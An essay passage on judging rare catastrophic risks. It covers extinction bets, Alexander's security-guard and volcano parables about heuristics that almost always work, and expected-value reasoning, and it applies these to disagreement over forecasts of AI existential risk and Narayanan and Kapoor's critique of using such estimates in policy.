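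Bets are much less informative about extinction. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) explains how he arranges them. He has paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if there are still people on Earth on 1 January 2030. Leaving interest aside, this is a good deal for Colburn only if the chance of the world ending by then is above one half.

If Caplan collects on his bet, that will be strong evidence against the view of anyone who was nearly certain of doom. Against someone who gave doom a 10% chance, the Bayes factor will be only 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The record of such bets is also subject to an extreme selection effect, because nobody would be left to read about one that the pessimists won.

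### Rules that are right 999 times in 1,000

Another Alexander essay, "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", describes a security guard at a pillow shop. The noises he hears are almost always the wind, so he stops getting up to look. He is right 99.9% of the time, and the shop could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it.

The shop pays him to tell a robber from the wind, and accuracy does not measure how well he does that. Suppose he hears 1,000 noises and one of them is a robber. If he ignores them all, he makes one mistake and is 99.9% accurate. A colleague who catches the robber but also raises 20 false alarms is only 98% accurate, even though she is the only one of the two who is useful to the shop.

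In another of Alexander's stories, a queen consults experts about a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest experts sometimes worry about the colour of the lava. Their rivals secretly follow the rule that it never erupts, and since they never raise a false alarm, the queen promotes them. Anyone who follows this rule has a 97% chance of a perfect record over a thirty-year career. After five hundred years every adviser follows the rule, and when the volcano erupts, nobody has warned the queen.

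Agreement among such experts also makes people too confident. Someone who thinks there is a 99.9% chance of no eruption may hear several experts agree and raise it to 99.999%. But if the experts were only following the same rule, their agreement adds no evidence, and the figure should stay at 99.9%.

The rule is still reasonable for most people, who can't investigate every miracle cure or claim about the end of the world and do well to ignore nearly all of them. Alexander accepts this. He objects to experts who claim to have investigated when they have only applied the rule. The rule is also reasonable when investigating wouldn't help, as it wouldn't if the guard couldn't tell a robber from the wind even after getting up to check.

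### Weighing a small chance against a large loss

Whether to act on an unlikely danger depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. Suppose that one noise in 1,000 is a robber, a robbery costs the shop $20,000, and checking a noise costs $2 of the guard's time and always prevents the robbery. Ignoring a noise costs the shop an average of $20, ten times the cost of checking. The guard should check every noise, even though he will find nothing 999 times out of 1,000. Checking stops being worthwhile only if fewer than one noise in 10,000 is a robber.

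People who want more precautions against AI often argue that a catastrophe is worth spending money to prevent even if it is improbable, so pointing out that one has never happened doesn't answer them.

The shop can estimate its risk from past noises and robberies, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. In another study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. A measure that removed a hundredth of the risk would have a 1 in 500 chance of preventing a catastrophe on the first estimate, and about a 1 in 83,000 chance on the second. Even if the two groups agreed about everything else, they could still differ by a factor of 167 over the measure's value.

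A very large loss can also make almost any probability seem important. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people is an expected loss of eight lives, and counting future generations makes the figure far higher. Someone could therefore justify almost any precaution by inventing a large enough danger, with no evidence for it. The same reasoning can support opposite precautions. A one-in-a-billion chance that delaying AI will leave humanity without a defence against a disease that kills everyone is also an expected loss of eight lives, so comparing the two losses can't settle whether to delay.

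Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They considered three ways of supporting such an estimate. An insurer can work from records of similar past cases, but there are none for AI. Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from a well-tested theory, but there is no such theory for extinction risk from AI. That leaves forecasters' personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to think anyone's is accurate about events this rare. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* adds, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research, that experts tend to overestimate risks from their own field and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy.

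Anyone's judgement would be hard to check. By the rule of three, somebody would need about 300 comparable forecasts of 1% in which the event never happened to show that a forecaster's "1%" is too high. No one has 300 resolved forecasts of human extinction, and the tournament's results suggest that people who forecast well on other subjects may not forecast extinction well.

This is a strong objection to using a precise figure to justify an expensive measure, but a weaker one to taking the danger seriously, because a government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate, which is that the risk is low enough to ignore. Luci's appeal to caution has the opposite weakness, because uncertainty alone does not determine how much to spend or on what.

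Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do some good even if the extinction risk turned out to be negligible. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would also protect people from ordinary criminals. Such policies avoid much of the argument about probabilities, but they don't cover every decision. A government must either allow a company to release a particular model or forbid it, and to choose, it needs some view of how dangerous the model is.
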